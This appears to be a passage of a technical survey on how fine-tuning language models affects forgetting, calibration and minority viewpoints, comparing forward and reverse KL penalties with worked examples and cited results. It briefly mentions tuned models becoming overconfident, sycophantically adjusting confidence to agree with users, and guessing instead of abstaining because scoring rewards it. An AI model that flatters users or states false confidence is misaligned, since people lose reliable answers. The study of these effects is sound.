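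In a more direct test, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network by SFT on labels drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. SFT's loss is therefore not what causes forgetting, since a network trained with the same loss on better-chosen labels forgets little.

That closest distribution is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up, which preserves the proportions between correct answers exactly. Reverse KL gives this solution directly. Forward KL is infinite for any model that never gives a wrong answer, but leaving out the terms for wrong answers gives the same solution.

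Self-SFT performed poorly even though it draws its data from the same kind of distribution, probably because its sample was too small. A modest sample represents the probabilities of a digit's ten possible labels well, but five long replies cannot represent all the ways a language model might answer a question. On MMLU, the small Llama model ended at a KL of 39.3 from its base after Self-SFT and 4.1 after GRPO, so Self-SFT probably finished far from the distribution that produced its data.

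Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting one. The proof assumes that each update fits the model almost completely to its current correct replies. In practice, training takes one small step before sampling again, and each step favours correct answers that are already common.

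A model that stays close to its base in KL can keep whole skills but lose the less common ways of using them. In the earlier example with one common and one rare correct answer, the closest model with 99% accuracy keeps their nine-to-one ratio and has a reverse KL of 2.22 nats. The model that follows the exact gradient of the reward without a penalty has a reverse KL of 2.31 nats, which is only slightly higher, but the rare answer's share of correct replies has fallen from 10% to 0.4%.

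### Theorems about old and new behaviours

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one:

π = w · old + (1 − w) · new

Their first theorem concerns SFT on examples of the new behaviour alone. Even if the model represents both behaviours perfectly, the forward KL is lowest when w, the weight on the old behaviour, is 0. When the behaviours do not overlap, keeping the old one raises the forward KL by −ln(1−w), which is 0.105 nats at w = 0.1.

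The theorem describes where training ends, but the old behaviour disappears more and more slowly. Without overlap, gradient descent on the log-odds of w gives

dw/dt = −w²(1 − w)

Falling from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as long as falling from 10% to 1%. A developer who stops training early may keep some of a behaviour that would disappear at the optimum.

The second theorem concerns reverse KL toward a target that already contains a share α of the old behaviour. The minimum is at w = α, so the model keeps the intended share. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan present the two results as a contrast between forward and reverse KL, but the targets differ as well. An appendix extends the first theorem to every smooth, strictly convex f-divergence, which includes reverse KL. Forward KL toward the mixed target also has its minimum at α. The full comparison is:

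| Target | Old behaviour's share under forward KL | Under reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour only | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with a share α of the old | α | α |

At the optimum, the old behaviour's survival depends on whether the target contains it, not on the direction of the fit. Go and colleagues make the same distinction between choosing a target and fitting a model to it.

A reverse KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a target that includes the old behaviour, but an ordinary reward can leave that behaviour with almost no probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give the old behaviour a share of exactly α by designing the reward to produce it. They also analyse TTT-Discover, which gives extra weight to high-reward replies. When the old and new behaviours overlap, its KL penalty prevents the old one from vanishing only if β exceeds a critical value.

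A third result is that reverse KL does less damage to the old behaviour the farther apart the peaks are, provided the old peak is already correct. Its pull on the old peak shrinks by a factor of exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. This factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

In this model, the old and new behaviours compete for the same total probability. That describes two ways of answering one prompt reasonably well, but it fits less well when a language model learns arithmetic and forgets history. Those skills involve different prompts, each with its own probabilities, and they affect each other through shared weights, which the theorems do not cover.

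### Cases where reinforcement learning forgets

The experiments above mostly used tasks that the models could already do fairly well. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose recent tasks that were less familiar to the model. They trained Qwen3-VL, which reads images and text, on five tasks in a row: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on each task just after learning it and again after all five.

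| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method. Reinforcement learning can clearly cause forgetting, though SFT still caused the most. General abilities also declined, with the model's average across eleven scores on other image benchmarks falling from 59.5 to 53.1 after GRPO, 50.9 after GSPO and 44.9 after SFT.

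Luo and colleagues argue that the ordinary KL penalty fails to prevent forgetting because it covers only the current task's prompts. In this table the penalty did help, cutting GRPO's loss by 40% at a cost of 0.7 points in learning, but they report that the benefit in final accuracy was not consistent across model sizes. They propose that the penalty should instead be

KL(old model‖current model), averaged over earlier tasks' prompts

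This is a forward KL, and they prove that it limits the fall in average reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, replies have H tokens and the average KL per token is D, the fall is at most √(HD/2). This bound is loose: with 500 tokens and a KL of only 0.001 nats per token, it allows a fall of 0.5. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which would give the same bound for reverse KL, so the change of prompts is a more important part of the proposal than the direction of the KL.

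Developers may no longer have the earlier data needed to compute this KL, so CPO instead finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further changes to them. Luo and colleagues derive CPO from a local approximation to forward KL, but reverse KL has the same local approximation. CPO's success is therefore evidence for protecting earlier tasks, but not for choosing one direction of KL over the other. Protecting a random set of weights of the same size gave a final accuracy of 56.15, almost the same as GSPO's, so the benefit depends on which weights are protected.

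On-policy data is also insufficient to prevent forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Both methods train the model on replies it generates, but in SDPO a copy of the model with extra information, such as a solution or feedback, acts as a teacher. SDPO moves the model's probabilities toward the teacher's at every token.

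The models were trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% on mathematics compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before the sequence began. A version of SDPO whose teacher closely followed the model's updates collapsed to nearly zero after the third task. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

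Both methods trained on the model's own replies, so the difference must come from how they used those replies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that SDPO changed the model's weights and replies more than GRPO did, which fits the idea that distance from the base model matters. The damage was concentrated on tasks that were related to the training data but did not benefit from it, and was not greatest on the least related tasks. After training on mathematics, for example, accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7% with SDPO but stayed at 62.8% with GRPO.

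GRPO probably gave different results in these two papers because one model had to change more than the other. Luo and colleagues' model began with only 3% to 21% accuracy on navigation, depending on the prompt, and had to learn much of the task from scratch. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far away.

### Replay and pretraining data

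If the survival of old behaviour depends on the target, the most direct remedy for forgetting is to put that behaviour into the training data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that when a fraction λ of the SFT data shows the old behaviour, the optimal model gives that behaviour probability λ, whatever share it had before. Adding old samples only to the model's side of the divergence leaves the old behaviour's learned weight at zero.

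Replay works differently with reverse KL because replay leaves the target unchanged. If the old behaviour has fallen to one reply in a thousand, most batches of 64 contain no example of it. If replay raises that share to 5%, fewer than 4% of batches miss it. Each old reply is then weighted at about one-fiftieth of its normal value, which keeps the average gradient the same but makes the signal small and regular instead of large and rare.

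InstructGPT's extra training term for pretraining documents is an early example of replay in reinforcement learning. It covers far more contexts than the reinforcement learning prompts do and can protect knowledge that no prompt in the new task would elicit. DPH-RL's stored replies offer similar but narrower protection, although they also preserved mathematics scores during training on database questions.

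Even a broad sample of pretraining text will probably miss any given very rare fact. If one document in a million mentions a fact, a replay set of 100,000 documents has only about a 10% chance of including it. Replay may still help indirectly by keeping the weights close to their earlier values, but developers who want to protect particular facts would do better to select documents that mention them.

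### Knowledge that a model stops showing

A model's test score can drop because training erased knowledge from the weights or because it taught the model to respond in a way that no longer uses that knowledge, so a lower score alone does not prove that the knowledge is lost.

One of Chen and colleagues' results looks more like the second case. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. It won none after SFT on Countdown, but 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task. Two passes over 10,000 number puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about ordinary conversation, but they may have taught it to treat every prompt as a puzzle.

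Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt restored abilities that models seemed to have forgotten. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning restored some abilities that SFT had damaged. These abilities could not have been restored so easily if the models had lost the underlying knowledge.

Shenfeld and colleagues also found changes in the models' internal representations. They used random Wikipedia paragraphs to score how closely each tuned model matched its base model in which paragraphs it represents as similar. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models with similar accuracy on the new task. SFT had reorganised how the model represents unrelated text. This makes it more plausible that the model lost knowledge, but a model could rearrange its representations and still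 retain the facts.

A relearning test could show whether a tuned model has lost facts or only suppressed them. Researchers would take facts that the model no longer gives, retrain it briefly on half of them and test it on the other half. If the model also recovered the untrained half, it had probably only suppressed the facts. A KL penalty cannot make this distinction, because it depends only on the probabilities of replies.

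### The missing tests of rare facts

None of the experiments in this section sorts its test questions by how often the training text mentions the answer. MMLU covers academic subjects, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and most of the other benchmarks measure skills such as reasoning, coding or reading charts. The experiments that vary the KL penalty switch it on or off without changing its direction. The experiments in this section therefore provide no direct evidence on whether forward KL preserves rare knowledge better than reverse KL.

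Average scores could easily hide such a loss. Suppose 1% of MMLU questions concern rarely mentioned facts, and a model answers all of them correctly before training but can only guess among the four options afterwards. Its MMLU score would fall by 0.75 points. In an average over five tests, like Chen and colleagues' measure of forgetting, the fall would be 0.15 points, smaller than most of the changes they report for GRPO.

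## Hedging and calibration in tuned models

A language model can express uncertainty by spreading its probability over several answers, by including a statement of confidence in its response, or by declining to answer. Fine-tuning can affect each of these separately. For example, a model might give the same answer in every sample and still label it as uncertain.

When a model lacks a fact, spreading probability over possible answers is a poor way to express doubt. If someone asks for a birthday that the training text never mentions, a calibrated base model spreads its probability over many dates, and nearly every date it gives is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good tuned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should say that it doesn't know. The paper also proves that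 for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, so hedging matters most for rare facts.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct:

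ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its ECE is 0, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

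### A question with a 70/30 answer

Suppose a base model cannot tell a set of questions apart. It answers X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time. X is correct for 70% of the questions and Y for the other 30%, so the model's ECE is 0. Developers then train it with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the average reward is 0.7 for X and 0.3 for Y.

Under reverse KL, the gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of X by e⁴, so the optimal model outputs X 99.2% of the time. Under forward KL, it outputs X 93.7% of the time. X is still right on only 70% of the questions, so the ECE rises to 0.29 under reverse KL and 0.24 under forward KL.

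Accuracy improves as calibration gets worse. The base model's sampled answers are right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 69.7% at the reverse KL optimum and 67.5% at the forward KL optimum. But a developer could reach 70% without any training by always taking the base model's most likely answer, and the model's probabilities would stay calibrated.

A much stronger penalty would limit the damage. Limiting X to 75% requires a β of about 1.6 under reverse KL or 1.5 under forward KL, and accuracy is only 60% at those settings. The choice of β matters far more here than the direction of the KL divergence.

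The next table repeats the calculation at β = 0.1 for questions with other splits.

| Base model's probability for X, and how often X is right | Reverse KL optimum | Forward KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.7% | 85.2% |
| 70% | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 99.996% | 98.9% |

Both optima exaggerate the model's confidence but keep the questions in the same order from least to most confident. A developer could therefore recover the base model's uncertainty by checking how often answers at each confidence level are correct. This is easier under forward KL, because reverse KL can require telling 99.2% from 99.996%, which takes access to the model's probabilities or a very large number of samples.

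### The f-DPO theorem and test

Wang and colleagues prove a theorem that limits how much calibration can change when a model stays close to its base. For KL, the difference in ECE between two models is at most

2√(2 · KL)

averaged over prompts. At a KL of 0.1 nats the limit is 0.89. ECE cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information once KL reaches 0.125 nats. When the common answer in the earlier 90/10 example rose from 90% to 99.9%, the reverse KL was about 0.10 nats and the ECE rose by only about 0.10.

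The proof bounds the change in ECE by four times the total variation distance, then applies Pinsker's inequality. With only two possible answers, the factor of four is unnecessary, which lowers the bound at a KL of 0.1 nats to 0.22. Like the earlier bounds based on Pinsker's inequality, the theorem applies equally to both directions of KL.

The proof also has a gap. It compares the model's probabilities with the truth on each prompt separately, while ECE pools all answers that have the same confidence. The bound can therefore fail for ordinary ECE, because a small KL does not guarantee a small change in ECE. For example, a model that gives two answers 50% each on every question has an ECE of 0. If it then moves 0.1% of probability toward the right answer each time, KL barely changes. But every answer with 50.1% confidence is now right and every answer with 49.9% is wrong, so the ECE jumps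 to about 0.5. This case is contrived, and the model has improved even though its ECE is worse.

To test the theorem, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH with six divergences, each at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and plotted ECE throughout training. ECE rose as training went on, but less so at larger β. They draw no conclusion about which divergence preserves calibration best. A ranking at equal β would be hard to interpret, because the models trained with forward KL learned very little on this dataset, and a model that learns little is less likely to become miscalibrated.

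The test provides little evidence about factual confidence. Each item was a pair of replies, and the model's confidence was its relative probability for the one that raters preferred. A low ECE means that these probabilities match how often raters agree with the model, whether or not the replies are true.

### Base and tuned models compared

The best-known measurement is from 2023, when OpenAI compared GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the tuned model was clearly worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts.

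They attribute the good calibration to the pretraining loss, which is a forward KL from the training text to the model. If raising or lowering the probability of all the texts the model considers likely would reduce this loss, training should already have made that change. Adding a forward KL penalty to a reward doesn't have the same effect, as the 94% in the example shows.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They measured confidence in four ways: the probability of the answer, the probability of "true" when asked whether an answer is correct, a stated percentage, and a rating on a seven-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows ECE averaged over the six models.

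| Measure of confidence | Base model | Tuned model, plain prompt | Tuned model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made every measure worse, and most of the decline remained when the researchers removed the chat format. But the base models' stated confidence was already poorly calibrated. A penalty that perfectly preserved the base model's stated confidence would also preserve its poor calibration, so good verbal hedging has to come from another source.

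Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, the model was more confident in it than when they presented the same answer as the user's. The difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true" and 27 points on the verbal scale. Presenting answers as the user's reduced the calibration error without retraining.

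The calibration gap between base and tuned models is larger on harder questions. On MMLU-Pro, *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07 for seven base models and 0.33 to 0.66 for their tuned versions. Gemma-3-27B's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48, while its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%. If all of that error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence rose from about 53% to 96%.

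Some of the uncertainty that a tuned model seems to have lost may show up when a question is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. Differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the total variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Sampling one phrasing repeatedly would therefore make the chat model look more certain than it is.

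There is less evidence about declining to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues, whose method appears below, cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark on which training models to reason often made them worse at recognising when to abstain. The studies above elicit confidence on fixed scales and do not count how often models hedge in ordinary replies.

### Why released models cannot isolate the divergence

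A released tuned model differs from its base model in its supervised data, its reward, its chat format and often several rounds of further training, only some of which may include a KL penalty. No released pair of base and tuned models comes with a third model trained the same way but with the KL penalty in the other direction.

SFT alone can cause overconfidence. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident on MMLU. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced the calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy. Since the penalty in RLHF usually pulls the model toward an SFT model, it can preserve this overconfidence whether it is mode-seeking or mass-covering.

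The reward is another possible cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often score confident replies higher, whether or not the replies are correct. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) traces overconfidence after preference training to a tendency to favour particular responses, which carries over to multiple-choice questions and makes the model settle on one option. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user.

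Controlled comparisons of training methods remove some of these differences. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, using SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation. Before any reasoning was written, the GRPO version's confidence had an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. After the reasoning was complete, its confidence helped identify correct answers. Voting among only the most confident 10% of solutions raised the GRPO version's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the SFT and distillation versions. Conclusions about reinforcement learning could therefore reverse depending on when confidence is measured.

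*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data, which included tasks where the model judged its own answers. SFT reached an ECE of 0.034, even though the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. The evidence that SFT causes overconfidence comes from different training data. SFT fits the frequencies in its data, so examples of right and wrong answers can teach a model how often it is right. Ordinary instruction data may contain few expressions of doubt.

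Distillation experiments do isolate the direction, though for fitting a teacher and not for a penalty toward a base model. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, students trained with reverse KL were much more confident than those trained with forward KL, and their wording was less varied. The paper traces this to one part of the reverse KL gradient. If q is the student's probability for the target token and D is the reverse KL between student and teacher over all the other tokens, that part is

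−q(1 − q) · D

Because this derivative is never positive, gradient descent always raises the target token's score, even when the student is already too confident. The student can reduce its loss by putting less weight on the tokens where it disagrees with the teacher. In fine-tuning, the divergence D would start at zero, so this pressure would appear only after the model had drifted from its base.

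*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* offers the closest reinforcement learning comparison, but it concerns the spread of a model's outputs and does not measure calibration. It compared forward and reverse KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and reverse KL worked better on mathematics. The suggested reason is that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Extra entropy improves calibration only where the model would otherwise be too confident.

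### Rewarding doubt

Changing the reward can affect hedging far more than changing the divergence. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9.

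Their proposal concerns evaluation, but developers could use the same scores as a training reward. Take a question on which a base model says "I don't know" 20% of the time and its guesses are right 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal model abstains this often:

| Score for a wrong answer | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 5.2% |
| −1 | 93% | 81% |

Forward KL preserves more abstention when the reward discourages it, and reverse KL produces more abstention when the reward encourages it. Both differences are small compared with the effect of penalising mistakes.

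In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a safeguard seems worth adopting. Four leading models from 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions, and the safeguard made a model abstain if two of its answers disagreed. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each mistake carried a one-point penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, even though the prompt explained the scoring, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

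A reward can also train stated confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and used the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing its most likely answer and reporting its true chance of being right. In the 70/30 example, answering X with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.40 for X with full confidence and 0.09 for Y with 30% confidence.

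The squared error matters because it is bounded. With a logarithmic penalty, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer would earn less on average whenever its chance of being right was below about 65%.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, after removing some of the relevant passages. They then tested the model on six other datasets.

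| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equaled its error rate, as it would if the model always claimed 100% confidence. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities of its answer tokens still separated them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72 on the same questions. In the mathematics experiment, the token probabilities were nearly uninformative, with an AUROC of 0.52, so this signal does not always survive.

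None of these runs used a KL penalty. The confidence reward made the model's stated confidence much better calibrated than the base model's, including on datasets outside the training task. A KL penalty toward the base model could at best have preserved the base model's calibration.

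## Minority viewpoints in tuned models

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so accuracy scores cannot show whether tuning has removed a viewpoint. Researchers instead ask a model poll questions and compare its answers with people's answers.

### Scoring a model against a poll

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the usual method, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of US adults. They give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability that its next token is each letter. They then exclude the refusal option and rescale the other probabilities to sum to one.

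They then measure the Wasserstein distance between these probabilities and the shares of respondents who chose each option. This distance is the smallest total movement of probability that would turn one distribution into the other, counting how many steps along the answer scale each part has to move. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". With N options, the score is

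1 − distance/(N − 1)

and a perfect match scores 1.

This score can favour a model that picks answers at random over one that always gives the most common answer. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options, the random model scores 0.83 and the other scores 0.67.

### Views in proportion, or several views in one answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent disagreement. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable), covers all the reasonable answers in one response. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request.

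Comparing a model's answers with poll results measures only distributional pluralism. If 10% of people hold a view, a distributionally pluralistic model gives it to about one user in ten, and the others may never see it. An Overton-pluralistic model shows the view to everyone, although its replies might hardly vary between samples.

Matching a model's answers to the opinions of a population requires choosing the population, and the model will then repeat harmful opinions as often as people in it hold them. Listing several views requires deciding which ones are reasonable, can make a weakly supported position look as credible as a strong one, and does not work when the answer has to be short.

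A KL penalty toward the base model may discourage Overton-style answers, which survey several positions. If the base model gives such answers in 1% of its replies and the tuned model does so in 90%, reverse KL is at least 3.8 nats and forward KL is at least 2.2. Both are large, even though the change gives minority views more exposure. Rewards can encourage such answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains even a small model to present several perspectives.

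### Raters who split 60/40

Suppose raters compare two replies that express opposing views, and 60% prefer the first and 40% the second. Suppose also that the base model gives each reply half the time. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to these preferences gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

Under reverse KL, the optimum multiplies the base model's odds of expressing the majority view by exp(0.405/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 58, so the view that 40% of raters preferred appears in only 1.7% of replies, compared with 11% under forward KL. At β = 1, reverse KL gives exactly a 60/40 split, because the exponential cancels the logarithm in the reward. The table also includes a 90/10 split among raters, again with a base model that expresses both views equally often.

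| Raters who prefer the minority view | β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 40% | 40.2% |
| 40% | 0.1 | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 17.8% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.00000003% | 2.2% |

Forward KL preserves more of the minority view at the same β, but it does not reproduce the raters' proportions. At β = 1, it nearly doubles the share of a view held by 10% of raters. It would need β = 0.97 to match a 60/40 split and β = 0.49 to match a 90/10 split, so no single β works for every question.

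Developers seldom use a β as high as 1. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1. A β of 0.1 raises the raters' preferences to the 10th power, and a β of 0.01 raises them to the 100th. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

The result also depends on how often the base model expresses a view. If 40% of raters prefer a view but the base model gives it only 10% of the time, tuning with reverse KL at β = 1 reduces that to 6.9%. The optimum multiplies the base model's probabilities by the raters' preferences, so a view that is uncommon in both becomes rarer than in either.

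The example assumes that raters choose the reply they agree with. They might instead prefer the clearer or more polite reply, or choose almost at random. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic HH, the dataset behind many of these experiments, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. When disagreement is noise, exaggerating the majority's preference can be useful, since it works like taking a vote among unreliable judges. But it would also suppress a real minority view, because the reward model cannot distinguish disagreement from error.

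### Preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model almost entirely ignores minority preferences. The paper shows that this can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly, because the penalty also brings in the base model's preferences.

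Their alternative target ignores the base model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

With two replies, this gives the raters' split exactly. To find a penalty that leads to this target, they add an unknown term R(π(y)) to each reply's reward. At the optimum,

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π)

must be the same for every reply. The target requires r(y) to equal ln π(y) plus a constant, so R + πR′ must equal −ln π plus a constant. Differentiating gives

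π R″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

and the solution is

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect the optimum, because C₁ adds the same amount to every reply and the last term averages to C₂ times the number of possible replies, whatever probabilities the model assigns. The average of −ln π is the model's entropy, so the method maximises average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy. This is the same as a reverse KL penalty with β = 1 toward a base model that assigns every possible reply the same probability.

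Xiao and colleagues also argue that replacing KL with another f-divergence does not remove the bias. The 60/40 example is consistent with this, although the difference between 1.7% and 11% could matter a great deal to someone looking for the minority view.

The basic method produced text that did not read like human writing. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model) exceeded 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. This is probably because the entropy term, like any entropy bonus, also spreads probability over nonsense, which the reward model may not score reliably.

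Xiao and colleagues apply the entropy term only where the base model's probability is above a threshold, and use an ordinary reverse KL penalty with a weight of 1 elsewhere. They tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The threshold presumably applies to individual tokens, since whole replies almost never have probabilities that high.

This version can leave rare options with less probability than the ordinary penalty does. Suppose a base model gives three equally rewarded options 50%, 40% and 10%, and the threshold is 0.3. The two common options each get a weight of 1 and the rare one gets 0.1, so the optimum is 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8%. Ordinary reverse KL would leave the rare option at 10%. This may help explain why Llama-2-7B's entropy was lower with the new method (0.79) than with ordinary RLHF (1.05) when β was 1 and the threshold was 0.3.

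The main test compared each model's relative probabilities for two replies with the reward model's preference between them. The gap, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The match to the reward model was closer, but the experiment did not compare the models with people's opinions. Reply length also complicates the result because longer replies have lower probabilities, and Llama's average length rose from 108 to 254.

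### Separate weights for entropy and cross-entropy

Slocum and colleagues keep the base model in the objective but reduce its influence. They start from the fact that reverse KL has two parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the tuned model's entropy. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −ln π_ref over the tuned model's replies, so it is large when those replies are unlikely under the base model. An ordinary penalty gives both parts the weight β. Soft Preference Learning, their method, gives the entropy its own weight, written γ here:

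maximise E[r] + γ H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

The optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/γ) · exp(r(y)/γ)

Setting γ = β gives ordinary RLHF, and a larger γ is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus with weight γ − β. In the DPO loss, the same change multiplies the tuned model's log ratio by γ and the base model's by β.

When γ is 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal tuned model keeps the raters' 60/40 split if the base model gives both views equally often. If the base model gives the 40% view only 10% of the time, the tuned model gives it 35% of the time, compared with 6.9% when γ and β are both 1. But when β is 0.1, the base model does little to rule out nonsense.

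The ratio γ/β acts as a temperature on whole replies. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token, so small chances of nonsense accumulate over a long reply and can change which replies are most likely. Slocum and colleagues' version keeps replies in the same order of likelihood, but they found that quality still declined at high ratios and that the method worked best at settings between ordinary training and proportional representation. At a ratio of 2 and β = 0.1, the 40% view in the even-base example would get only about 12%, close to what a forward KL penalty gives at the same β.

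One study trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic HH and compared its own method with DPO sampled at various temperatures. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO in all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. When the comparison also included DPO with more selective sampling methods, the study's method was best in six of the nine.

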